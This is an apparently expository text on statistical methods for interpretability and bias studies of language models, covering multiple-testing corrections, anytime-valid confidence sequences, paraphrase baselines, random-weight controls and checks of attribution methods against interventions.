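In *After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026), whether a result is significant depends on the choice of family. The paper tests whether an AI agent does better on a new task when given a record of an earlier task that it failed and then repaired. In one setting, the agent completed 40 of 100 tasks with a summary of the repaired work and 52 with the summary plus the actions it had taken. Fourteen tasks changed from failure to success and two from success to failure. The exact McNemar test, which is a sign test for yes-or-no outcomes, gives p = 0.0042.

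Zhang and Lin applied the Holm correction to six tests about what to keep from a repaired task and got an adjusted p-value of 0.025. Applying it to all 24 main tests in the paper gave 0.075. They report both and say that significance depends on the scope of the comparison. They chose the families of tests after collecting the data, so neither figure is better justified than the other.

With BH, the larger family would have lowered the adjusted p-value instead of raising it. The adjusted p-value is again 0.025 among the six tests but about 0.014 among the 24, because six results in the larger family have even smaller p-values. A larger family is therefore not always the more cautious choice. Both values overstate the strength of the result, since a test that treated related tasks as clusters gave p = 0.047 before any correction.

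A drop in the number of significant results after correction doesn't always come from the correction. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested methods for finding the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. They compared each method with a simple rule that ignores the run's content, such as always naming the last step. Of 30 combinations of method and benchmark, eight beat the rule with a bootstrap interval that excluded zero, and six remained significant after BH.

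The other two had p-values above 0.05 even before the adjustment, because those p-values came from a permutation test whose results did not match the bootstrap intervals. BH never lowers a p-value, so these two would have failed with or without it. Readers need the raw and adjusted p-values from the same test to see what a correction did.

### Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg

Holm suits a short list of claims that must each hold individually. Naagarajan and Streif, for example, specified three tests in advance for their main claims and corrected them with Holm. They labelled most of the others exploratory and left them uncorrected, noting that several had p-values near 0.04 and would not remain significant after correction across all the tests. This division is reasonable as long as readers can tell which tests belong to each group.

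BH is better than Holm for scanning many layers or heads to find candidates for further study. With 144 tests, no result is significant under Holm unless the smallest p-value is below about 0.00035. BH uses the same threshold for the smallest p-value, but if 50 p-values are at or below 0.017, all 50 results are significant. A few false leads do little harm if the researcher then tests the candidates on new sentences.

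With permutation tests, the choice between Holm and BH can determine whether any result is significant. The smallest possible p-value from 10,000 shuffles is about 0.0001. Holm's first threshold in a family of 1,000 tests is 0.00005, so no result could be significant under Holm, however large the effect. BH could keep results at the minimum p-value if there were at least two of them.

Holm also becomes stricter than necessary when tests overlap. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* gives the example of a list that includes the same method twice under different names. The duplicate adds no information, but it raises the number of tests, which tightens the thresholds for the rest. If every p-value in the table above were entered twice, only the 0.001 result would remain significant under Holm. The same five would remain significant under BH, because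 each p-value's rank would double along with the number of tests.

Singh and colleagues recomputed their score with all 63 possible combinations of its six components. On the main set of maths problems, between 84.1% and 90.5% of the combinations were significantly positive before correction, depending on the model and software. Holm reduced this range to between 65.1% and 84.1%, while BH left it unchanged. The combinations overlap heavily, which explains some of the reduction under Holm.

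BH is also lenient here because its cutoff is q multiplied by the share of tests that are significant. With q = 0.05 and 84% of results passing, the cutoff is about 0.042, hardly stricter than 0.05. It is much stricter only when few results are significant, so in a study where nearly every attention head responds to the edit, nearly every head will pass.

A sign-flip test can account for the correlations while still limiting the family-wise error rate. For each shuffle, the researcher reverses the signs of the differences for randomly chosen pairs, using the same reversals for every metric and layer, and records the largest absolute t statistic in the family. An observed t is significant if its absolute value exceeds 95% of these maximums. When layers are nearly identical, the maximum over 32 of them is hardly larger than the value for one, so testing all 32 raises the significance threshold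 only slightly.

These procedures do not change the estimated effects. They also do not repair a badly designed test, because adjusting p-values does not change what is being tested (Singh et al.).

### Checking the results before the study is finished

The usual corrections assume that the number of pairs did not depend on the results, but researchers often look at the p-value and add more pairs if it isn't yet significant. If the null hypothesis is true and a researcher checks after 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 pairs, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. With no limit on the number of pairs, a false positive is eventually certain.

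BH can't correct for this, because its input p-values are already too small. Researchers can avoid the problem by setting the number of pairs in advance or by using anytime-valid methods, whose guarantees hold regardless of how often the researcher looks or when they stop.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies confidence sequences to interpretability. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true average at one sample size chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. The researcher can therefore stop collecting data as soon as an interval excludes zero.

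The simplest version divides the 5% error among the looks, giving the n-th look 0.05 × 6/(π²n²), which adds up to 5% over infinitely many looks. The intervals are very wide because they use only the range of the metric, not how much the data vary. For a change in attribution share, which must lie between −100 and 100 percentage points, the interval after 200 pairs is about ±38 points. An ordinary interval would be ±1.4 points if the differences had a standard deviation of 10 points.

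A better method is based on betting. A gambler starts with $1 and, before seeing each new pair, stakes part of the money on whether the metric will rise or fall. A paired difference of d, which lies between −1 and 1, multiplies the gambler's capital by 1 + λd, where the stake λ is based on the earlier pairs. If the true average difference is zero, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore check the result after every pair and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level once the capital reaches $20.

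The betting method gives narrower intervals when the data vary little. Asiaee compared two ways of simplifying a small image classifier by running both on the same inputs and interventions. The rates at which the two simplified versions disagreed with the original network differed by 0.033. The simple interval around that difference was ±0.067, which includes zero, while the betting interval was ±0.016, which excludes it. In tests of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the half-widths after 2,000 samples were about 0.070 for the simple interval and 0.005 for the betting interval.

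A researcher who scans many components still has to correct for the number of tests. Asiaee mainly recommends Bonferroni, which tests each of K components at level 0.05/K, but suggests an FDR method based on e-values as a replacement. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, such as the gambler's capital. The e-value version of BH keeps the k largest values if each is at least m/(kq). With ten tests at 5%, a single result needs a capital of $200, while five results need $40 each. Unlike BH, this method controls the FDR under any dependence between the tests.

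Anytime-valid methods need stronger evidence than a t-test on the same number of pairs, and the versions described here require a metric with known bounds. Shares of attribution have such bounds, but raw scores would need clipping, which changes the quantity being tested. When a model can process another 200 sentences in a few minutes, setting the number of pairs in advance is easier and gives narrower intervals. Anytime-valid methods are more useful when each measurement takes a lot of compute, as it can when an attribution method needs hundreds of runs of a large model per sentence.

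These methods also cover only additional pairs. A researcher who tries another metric or layer after seeing the results has enlarged the family of tests and has to repeat the correction with the new tests included.

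## Comparing the edit with a harmless edit

A result can remain significant after correction and still have nothing to do with the property the researcher meant to change. With enough pairs, even replacing "film" with "movie" could give a significant result in the same test used for a change to the passive voice.

Even a model's answers can depend on trivial details. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) edited 677 school maths problems by either swapping the characters' names or reformatting the numbers, for example from "60%" to "60 percent". The edits changed a right answer to a wrong one on 28.8% to 45.1% of the problems, depending on the model. The three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, always output the most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause these changes.

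Attributions can change even when the prediction doesn't. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which changing "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key" left a classifier's prediction the same, but the correlation between the two sets of attributions was −0.05. This is a worst case, because the paper's method searches for the fluent substitutions that change the attributions most. An ordinary synonym would probably change them less, but the example shows why zero change is a poor baseline.

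### Subtracting the harmless change

A better standard is the change that a harmless edit causes in the same sentences. For "The critic praised the film", one candidate is "The critic spoke highly of the movie", which keeps the active voice and roughly the same content. Like the passive version, it has seven words and differs from the original by four word insertions and substitutions.

The table adds invented differences for such paraphrases to the eight sentences in the running example. All values are percentage points of attribution on the subject noun.

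| | Differences for the eight sentences | Mean | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 4, 1, 6, −2, 5, 3, 0, 7 | 3 | 2.72 | 0.030 |
| Paraphrase | 3, 2, 4, 0, 3, 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 4.32 | 0.0035 |
| Passive minus paraphrase | 1, −1, 2, −2, 2, 2, −1, 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The paraphrase has a smaller average effect than the passive but a lower p-value, because its differences vary less. The last row compares the two edits directly: the average effect of the passive is 1 point larger, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 2.9. Two thirds of the apparent effect of the passive therefore also appears when the sentence stays active, and eight sentences are too few to tell whether the remaining third is real.

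For a signed metric, this test is simpler than it looks. If m is the metric on the original, m′ on the modified example and m″ on the paraphrase, then

(m′ − m) − (m″ − m) = m′ − m″.

The original sentence's score cancels, so the test compares the passive sentence directly with the paraphrase. An unusually low score on the original would raise both differences equally, so it does not affect the result.

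### The case for a matched paraphrase

Yang and colleagues developed this kind of comparison for prompts. They argue that every edit is a compound treatment, because a researcher who wants to change a variable, such as a patient's gender, can change only words. The text could say "male", use "he" or give the patient a man's name. Causal inference often assumes that all versions of a treatment have the same effect, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. If a model responds differently to these wordings, the assumption fails and "the effect of gender" has no single value.

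Researchers can define the treatment so narrowly that only one version remains, or try many versions and show that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead estimate an average effect and check whether it is larger than the effect of a harmless rewording.

Larger rewordings change more answers, so each paraphrase is matched in size to its targeted edit. The size of an edit is the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions divided by the length of the original. A language model paraphrases the original, with feedback on how much it has changed, and gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the targeted edit's size. For a gender swap that changed one token, the paraphrase replaced "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

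The main test uses a distance d between the model's answer probabilities for two prompts. If p is the original prompt, p′ the targeted edit and p″ the paraphrase, the test statistic is based on

Δ = d(p, p′) − d(p, p″).

A distance can't be tested against zero because it is never negative. The difference between two distances, Δ, can have either sign, so a one-sided paired t-test can check whether Δ is positive on average.

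Their opening example uses 919 medical exam questions to which the patient's gender is irrelevant. An 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer to 14.9% of them after a gender swap and to 14.1% after a matched paraphrase (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrases, the 14.9% rate would look like clear evidence of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, but the difference was significant (p = 0.038).

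Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influence models more than they influence human experts. They applied four edits to 100 patient descriptions: swapping gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe", and adding expressive words such as "really". They compared these edits with paraphrases in 120 tests, covering three questions per patient, two Llama models and five measures of change. Only five tests were significant after a Bonferroni correction within groups of 12, all for expressive language in the smaller model.

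This is weaker evidence against a gender effect than the count suggests, because a test with 100 descriptions and a threshold of about 0.004 would miss a small effect. Yang and colleagues checked the method by asking "Is this patient male?" after swapping the gender. In the smaller model, the share of answers that changed was 84 percentage points higher than after a paraphrase. This shows that the method can detect an effect this large, but it is little evidence that it can detect a small one.

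The method did detect the gender bias in the biographies of professors and nurses, of which there were 4,472. In the larger of two Qwen models, swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, but the shift in the log-odds of "professor" had a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies, so a shift of about 0.5 could seldom change an answer.

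Because Δ does not measure direction, it can miss a consistent shift. Suppose an edit raises a noun's share of attribution by 3 points in every sentence, while a paraphrase raises it by 3 points in half of the sentences and lowers it by 3 in the rest. The distances are identical, so Δ is zero for every sentence, even though the average signed change is 3 points for the edit and 0 for the paraphrase.

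This may have affected their test of 14 demographic changes in 70 decision scenarios. They found no change whose effect exceeded that of the paraphrases, even though describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of the five measures records whether "yes" became more or less likely. A paired t-test comparing the log-odds of "yes" under the new description and under the paraphrase would be more sensitive to a consistent shift.

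All these experiments measure outputs, so applying the method to attributions extends it. The main argument still applies because it concerns the edit, regardless of what the researcher measures. The matching rule may not apply, since some interpretability metrics depend more on sentence length or word position than on the share of tokens changed.

### Harmless edits and internal metrics

Studies of internal metrics suggest that the problem is at least as serious for them. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured how strongly activations at different token positions vary together in multiple-choice prompts. One of the study's measures was the ratio of the covariance between answer options to the covariance within them. Edits that changed the meaning lowered this ratio in late layers more than superficial control edits did. But rewrites that preserved the meaning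 also had large effects, sometimes larger than edits that changed it. Eliasof concludes that the comparison does not isolate meaning.

Eliasof also ran a stricter comparison with exactly matched token counts. One prompt said "Alice is left of Bob" and asked who was on the left. The semantic edit changed "left of" to "right of", and the harmless edit renamed the people Clara and David. In both models tested, reversing the relation had a larger effect than renaming the people. One model was tested on 30 pairs and the other on 20.

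However, the metric compares the context's covariance with the correct answer to its covariance with the wrong one. Reversing the relation makes Bob the correct answer, which swaps the two terms. If the activations had not changed, the metric would still have changed sign after the reversal but stayed the same after renaming. Eliasof acknowledges that the effect includes this relabelling. Comparing Alice with Bob in the same order in both versions would remove the relabelling.

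Shimgekar and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare the effects of adding a single random or toxic word to the end of a question. They measured how much "variant" features, the quarter whose activation varied most across the added words, influenced the answer. On one set of science questions, random words raised this influence by 54.7%, while mildly, moderately and highly toxic words raised it by 21.1%, 27.1% and 70.3%, respectively.

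Their t-tests compare each group of words with the unedited question, so they don't show that toxicity matters beyond the presence of an extra word. A rough calculation from the reported averages and t statistics suggests that the gap between highly toxic and random words would be significant only if their effects had a correlation above about 0.93 across the observations. They also selected features whose activation changed, so some change in activation was bound to appear. The selection affected influence less, but influence changed by an average of 49% in either direction, only slightly more than the 45% for randomly chosen features.

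When nearly everything responds to an edit, correcting for multiple tests helps little. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave a model a passage with one of several instructions of equal length. Some required the model to identify the passage's language, while the control asked only whether the passage contained a question mark. Of 96 attention heads in four layers, 94 showed a significant change in attention to the passage even after BH correction at q = 0.05. Mazaheri calls the correction uninformative.

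Mazaheri compared the 24 heads in layer 39, the layer of interest, with the 72 in the three other layers. The median change was 1.90 times as large in layer 39, but the largest change was only 1.16 times as large. Dividing the largest change in layer 39 by the median in the other layers would give 4.5, but because this ratio compares a maximum with a median, even a randomly chosen set of heads typically gives 3.46. Mazaheri reports no p-value because a claim about a layer needs layers as its unit of analysis, and the study measured only four.

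Control heads can show whether a layer responds more than its neighbours, but not which property of the instruction caused the response. To identify that property, the study would need another instruction with the same meaning, such as a reworded request for the passage's language.

The comparison prompts also have to match in less obvious ways. In Mazaheri's main experiment, every prompt contained a table of the possible languages. When only the prompts that needed the table included it, the main effect, measured on a different metric, was 26% larger.

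Researchers can make a similar comparison when they edit the model instead of the input. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changes a fact stored in a model's weights and compares attribution graphs from before and after the edit. It uses rephrased prompts and prompts about other subjects to find what else the edit changes.

### Significant in one test but not in another

Papers often compare two kinds of edit by testing whether each has a significant effect. Suppose, in a larger invented study of 200 sentences, the passive raises a metric by 1.5 points and a negation raises it by 1.2. Both sets of differences have a standard deviation of 10. The passive's effect is significant (p = 0.035) and the negation's isn't (p = 0.09), but these results don't by themselves show that the model responds to structure and not to meaning.

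The two effects differ by only 0.3 points. If the two sets of differences are uncorrelated, the standard error of that gap is 1 point and the p-value is about 0.76. Even when two edits have the same true effect, one test is often significant while the other is not. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, this happens in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of studies.

On the medical exam questions, the gender swap had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase in the larger model but not in the smaller one. This doesn't show that the larger model is more sensitive to gender. The excess was 1.4 percentage points in the larger model and 0.8 in the smaller, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 1.3 points, judging by the p-values, so the 0.6-point gap between the models is well within chance.

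Significant results for both edits don't show that their effects are equal. Yang and colleagues reran a study of racial bias in pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, an early language model, and found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups. In four of the five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This is a reason to doubt that race caused the differences, as they argue, but the group difference could still be larger than the effect of the paraphrase or go in the opposite direction.

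In each case, the remedy is to subtract one effect from the other within each sentence and test the difference. When a study covers many layers, it is better to run this test on passive minus paraphrase in every layer and apply the BH procedure once, to the resulting p-values. If a researcher instead corrected the passive and paraphrase tests separately and kept the layers where only the passive was significant, they would discard a layer with p-values of 0.001 for the passive and 0.04 for the paraphrase, and could keep one with 0.02 and 0.06.

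When a structural edit is compared with a semantic one, each should be matched to a harmless paraphrase of similar size. "The critic did not praise the film" has seven words, like the passive sentence, so one paraphrase can roughly match both. Its score then cancels, leaving the passive score minus the negated score. If the edits differ a lot in size, each needs its own paraphrase. The test then combines four scores instead of two, and it needs twice as many sentences for the same precision if the scores are about equally noisy and independent.

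The choice of metric also affects what the comparison means. If the passive raises a noun's share by 3 points and the negation lowers it by 3, the signed effects differ by 6 points, although the model is equally sensitive to both edits. Signed differences are therefore suited to testing whether the two edits shift attribution in different directions. A researcher who wants to claim that a model is more sensitive to structure than to meaning should instead compare the distances, after subtracting those for matched paraphrases.

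### Testing for no change

Researchers sometimes want to claim that an edit does nothing, or nothing beyond what a paraphrase does. A non-significant result can't establish this, so they need an equivalence test, the pair of one-sided tests mentioned earlier. They set a limit L on what counts as negligible, then test the hypotheses that the true average is −L or lower and that it is L or higher. If they can reject both at the 5% level, the true average is probably between −L and L. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −L and L gives the same result.

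Suppose the researcher had decided in advance to treat an excess over the paraphrase of less than 2 points as negligible. In the running example, the 90% interval for the excess runs from −0.5 to 2.5 points. The test rejects an average excess of −2 points or lower (p = 0.004) but not one of 2 points or higher (p = 0.13). The eight sentences therefore do not establish either a difference or equivalence between the passive and the paraphrase, as is common in small studies.

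The question can be answered with more sentences. If the true excess is zero and s is the standard deviation of the differences, 80% power requires about (2.93 × s/L)² pairs. The 2.93 is the sum of 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided test at 5%, and 1.28, which gives each test a 90% chance of success so that both succeed about 80% of the time. With s = 2.27 points, as in the example, a limit of L = 1 point requires about 45 pairs.

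A harmless edit can help the researcher choose L. If paraphrases typically move a metric by 2 points, few readers will care about an effect of 0.2. The researcher should measure this typical movement on separate sentences, because a limit chosen after seeing the results can make almost any study show equivalence.

By this standard, the result for the smaller model on the medical questions is inconclusive. The 90% interval for the excess, again estimated from the p-value, runs from about −1.4 to 3.0 percentage points, so the gender swap could account for up to a fifth of the 14.9% of answers that changed. Yang and colleagues describe such results as indistinguishable from the paraphrase, not as an absence of bias.

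### Choosing the harmless edit

The conclusion could depend on which harmless edit is used as the baseline. When Han and colleagues edited maths problems, changing the names turned 27.3% of one model's answers from right to wrong, while reformatting the numbers did so for 63.1%. Both edits leave the maths unchanged. A targeted edit that affected 45% of answers would seem important compared with the name change but not compared with the reformatting.

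A baseline edit is too strict if it changes something that matters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrases may not fully preserve meaning, particularly in medical text, where small changes in wording can shift the emphasis. If a paraphrase does change the meaning, the targeted edit has to exceed an effect that comes partly from that change. Choosing paraphrases for their effect on attributions, as Ivankay and colleagues did for a different purpose, would make the baseline far too strict.

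A baseline edit that changes too little of the text can exaggerate the effect of the edit being tested. Yang and colleagues also tried a baseline that added a fixed, irrelevant sentence to the start of each prompt. Expressive language changed the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to the question about managing at home 10 percentage points more often than this baseline did, a highly significant difference. It changed them only 2 points more often than a matched paraphrase did, which was not significant. But when the paraphrases were meant to change more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 came within tolerance, and the rest changed too few.

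The least strict baseline is the model's own random variation. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample many answers to an original prompt and an edited one. They measure how similar the answers are within and between the two sets, then shuffle the answers between the sets to see how large a difference chance would produce. This tests whether the edit changed the distribution of answers in a way the similarity measure can detect. When Yang and colleagues ran such a test on MedPerturb, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model were significant. Twelve of those 14 were not significant when compared with the paraphrases, although the tests also differed in other ways. If an attribution method gives the same scores every time, its random variation is zero, so any change would exceed it.

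Rauba and colleagues also use harmless edits to check their test. They compare how often it detects a change after edits that should alter medical advice, such as a different cholesterol level, with how often it does so after edits that shouldn't, such as a different name. They call detections after the harmless edits false positives. But if the model gives different advice to a patient with another name, the test has correctly detected a fault in the model. The same check would be useful in an attribution study, where a researcher could test every metric and layer on the harmless edit and report how many results remain significant after correction.

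Whether an edit counts as harmless depends on the question being studied. Changing a sentence from active to passive paraphrases it, so this could be the harmless edit in a study of negation. In a study of the passive, the harmless edit should change the wording but keep the active voice. Asking a language model only to paraphrase would not ensure this, because some of its paraphrases might be passive.

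A fixed sentence can also shift a signed metric in one direction. In the study of pain treatment, changing the patient from white to Asian lowered GPT-2 Large's log-odds of recommending treatment by 0.087 relative to a version with a fixed sentence (p < 0.001), but by 0.004 relative to a paraphrase (p = 0.43). All the edits went in the same direction, so the estimate included any shift caused by the fixed sentence.

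This problem largely didn't affect the biographies because half the swaps went from male to female and half the other way. If the true effect is β, the baseline shifts the metric by b and the direction of the swap is c = ±1, then each difference is βc − b plus noise. Multiplying by c gives β − bc plus noise, and the bc term averages to zero when the directions are balanced. The two baselines gave similar results for the larger model, −0.485 and −0.488. An attribution study can balance directions too, by starting half its pairs from passive sentences and rewriting them as active. This removes any effect of rewriting in general, but not effects of the passive's two extra words, which are present whichever version came first.

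Several paraphrases per sentence are better than one, because averaging their scores reduces the noise from any particular choice of words, and the spread among the scores shows how much that choice matters. With 19 paraphrases per sentence, the researcher can also count the sentences in which the targeted edit changes the metric more than every paraphrase does. If the targeted edit were just another paraphrase, this would happen in about one sentence in 20.

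It also helps to specify one strict and one lax baseline in advance and report both. An effect that exceeds the strict baseline is hard to attribute to general sensitivity to wording. If an edit's effect doesn't exceed even the lax baseline, as with the gender edits on MedPerturb, there is little reason to believe the edit has a specific effect, provided the study had enough power to detect one.

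## Checking that the metric reflects the model's computation

Comparing an edit with a harmless one can link a change in a metric to the property the researcher meant to change. Concluding that the model's computation changed requires further evidence, because the attribution method may respond to something other than what the model has learned, or may misidentify which words and components matter.

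A change in computation has to mean that the model relies on different words or components, or combines them differently. A change in activations is not enough, because any edit to the input sentence causes one. Similarly, a calculator holds different numbers when it adds 2 and 3 than when it adds 4 and 5, but it performs the same operation.

### Random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis did not correct for the large number of places tested in the brain, so it found some where activity seemed to respond to the photographs.

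*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. It ran this network on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. It then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some of the p-values were below 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

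A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but the classifier's success is harder to dismiss. Even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activation, so a classifier can learn which patterns go with words like "terrible". More data would make this result more significant.

Paired tests have the same weakness. Suppose an untrained network spreads attribution evenly over the words. Each word in "The critic praised the film" gets 20%, and each word in the seven-word passive version gets 14.3%. The verb's share falls by 5.7 points, and it falls in every other sentence too, so the paired t-test gives a tiny p-value. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove this result, because the change is real even though it has nothing to do with training. The 9-point fall in the earlier invented example looks less impressive by comparison.

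The remedy is to run the whole procedure on many random networks, with the same pairs and the same metric. If T is the trained model's result, such as its average paired difference, and B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with a result of at least T) / (B + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this formula to classifiers trained on BERT's activations, using 100 random versions of the network. With 1,000 film-review sentences, the sentiment classifiers did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained model. They did not do significantly better than classifiers trained on the random networks in any layer, although the gap grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the classifiers did significantly better than those on the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may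 still contain grammatical information. Much of it is already available from the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the input, and random layers preserve it.

What to randomise depends on the question. To study how the small model Pythia-160M represents places, the paper kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings of place names alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network, significantly lower than in the trained model. Randomising the embeddings as well would have made it look as if the layers had added information that the embeddings already contained. A researcher can also reinitialise a single block of layers, or use a checkpoint from partway through training.

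The p-value from this test is less useful than the size of the gap between the trained and random-weight models, since we already know that training changes a network. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of brain activity, treats its random-weight models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing trained models with them shows how much training adds to what the architecture and tokenizer provide.

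The p-value is also coarse. With 100 random networks, it can't go below 0.0099. In a family of 144 tests, the BH procedure at 5% therefore can't reject any null hypothesis unless it rejects at least 29.

The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test. A metric can depend on training and still misidentify what the model uses.

### Pairs with a known answer

Researchers can also check a metric on pairs where they already know what should change. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, needed such pairs to interpret weak results. They studied features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoder had 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small. They scored the features with SHAP, which divides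 a prediction among its inputs according to how much each one adds, on average, to combinations of the others.

In ordinary text, nobody knows how much each feature matters. If SHAP scores hardly correlate with the effects of changing the features, the scores may be wrong, or the experiment may be unable to show that they are right. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore took film-review sentences with exactly one sentiment word and deleted that word. They also made pairs by taking neutral sentences and adding "it was" followed by a sentiment word.

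The first check was whether the edit changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word, which should fall after the deletion of a positive word. The preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs and 70% of the insertion pairs. The second check was whether the attributions could pick out the features whose activation had changed. This was measured by AUROC, the chance that a changed feature gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

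| Edit | Output moved as expected | AUROC, SHAP | AUROC, classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the sentiment word | 77% | 0.520 | 0.503 |
| Adding a sentiment clause | 70% | 0.792 | 0.610 |

SHAP was hardly better than guessing after a deletion, even though the model's output usually changed. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. They conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence.

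The comparison somewhat favors insertions, though, because the study reads the features at the last token of the sentence. The added clause puts the sentiment word right beside that token, whereas a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. Testing insertions in the middle of a sentence would show how much of the gap comes from position.

A non-significant result from this procedure does not show that deleting a word leaves the features unaffected, because the procedure misses changes in the features even when they are known to be there.

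SHAP measures contributions relative to a set of background examples. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a fixed background from the training data and drew the unchanged features at random. Either of two alternatives would have predetermined the result. Using the original sentence as the background would have made the scores proportional to the change in activation, inflating the AUROC. Drawing the unchanged features from those with the highest average SHAP scores would have pushed the AUROC towards zero.

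A researcher studying passives in a sentiment classifier could replace "praised" with "watched" in a few hundred active sentences. If the classifier's output moves towards neutral but the verb's share of attribution doesn't fall, the metric is a poor test of whether the passive makes the verb less important. Yang and colleagues used the question "Is this patient male?" for a similar check. A check with a known answer works best when the expected effect is about as large as the one under study.

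### Intervening on components

Xie and Al-Moubayed found that repeating a result with a second attribution method is weak evidence for it. When the classifier was a small neural network, the scores from SHAP and two gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. But when the researchers strengthened each feature inside GPT-2, the size of the effect correlated with the scores at only 0.20 to 0.28, and the direction of the effect had no significant correlation with them. With a linear classifier, the three methods agreed perfectly because they reduce to the same formula.

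Part of that gap also arises because the attributions explained a separate classifier trained on the features, while the interventions measured GPT-2's preference between two words. A feature could help the classifier predict sentiment even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful".

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared attribution and intervention on the same output in two reward models, which score answers so that developers can train language models to give better ones. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of its final activations, which are the sum of what every attention layer and MLP layer (the two main types of layer in these networks) has added. Apart from a normalisation step, the score is therefore an exact sum of contributions from the 64 layers.

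Nadaf ranked the layers by this contribution, then by their activation patching effect. To measure a layer's effect, Nadaf ran the model on the better of two answers, replaced that layer's activations with those from the worse answer, and recorded how much the score changed. If the contributions showed which layers mattered, the two rankings would be similar. Their correlation ranged from −0.45 to 0.13 and averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one example, the three largest contributions came from the last three MLP layers, while the three largest patching effects came from layers at the very start of the network.

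Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths compensate when one late layer is disrupted, but nothing can compensate for the loss of an early one. That can't fully explain the result for the last MLP layer, because no later layer can compensate for it. More likely, that layer adds about the same amount to both answers' scores, so swapping its activations makes little difference. The early layers pass the wrong answer's words to everything that follows. A contribution measures what a layer adds directly, whereas patching measures everything that depends on the difference between two inputs.

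Each correlation also comes from a single pair of answers, as Nadaf acknowledges. The reported p-values, one as low as 0.0002, are valid only if the 64 layers are independent observations, which they are not. The study is good evidence that the two rankings can disagree badly, but it provides little evidence of how often they do.

In a paired study, the natural intervention is to patch activations from one example in a pair into the other. If an edit raises the attribution on one attention head, the researcher can run the model on the original example, insert that head's activations from the modified example and see whether the output moves towards the modified example's output. Doing this for every pair gives another set of paired differences, which the researcher can test against the effect of patching randomly chosen heads. If the output doesn't move, the change in attribution may still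 be real, but there is much weaker evidence that the head carries the effect of the edit.

### Removing the tokens

When attributions are for words instead of components, researchers can test them by removing words and checking whether the prediction holds. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. An empty input scores 0.50. If the attributions rank "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest, and keeping only those two words gives a score of 0.72, they preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the evidence.

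A score of 79% means little on its own, because any two words might score highly. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size. If the chosen words score higher than 46 of them, the win rate is 92%. But when the researcher keeps the same attributions and replaces the other words with random words from other texts instead of deleting them, the score falls to 61% and the win rate to 68%.

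They ran this test on seven language models and four datasets, each time keeping the 20% of tokens with the highest attributions. The table gives some win rates for attention-based attributions.

| Model and task | Deleting the other tokens | Replacing the other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
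| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

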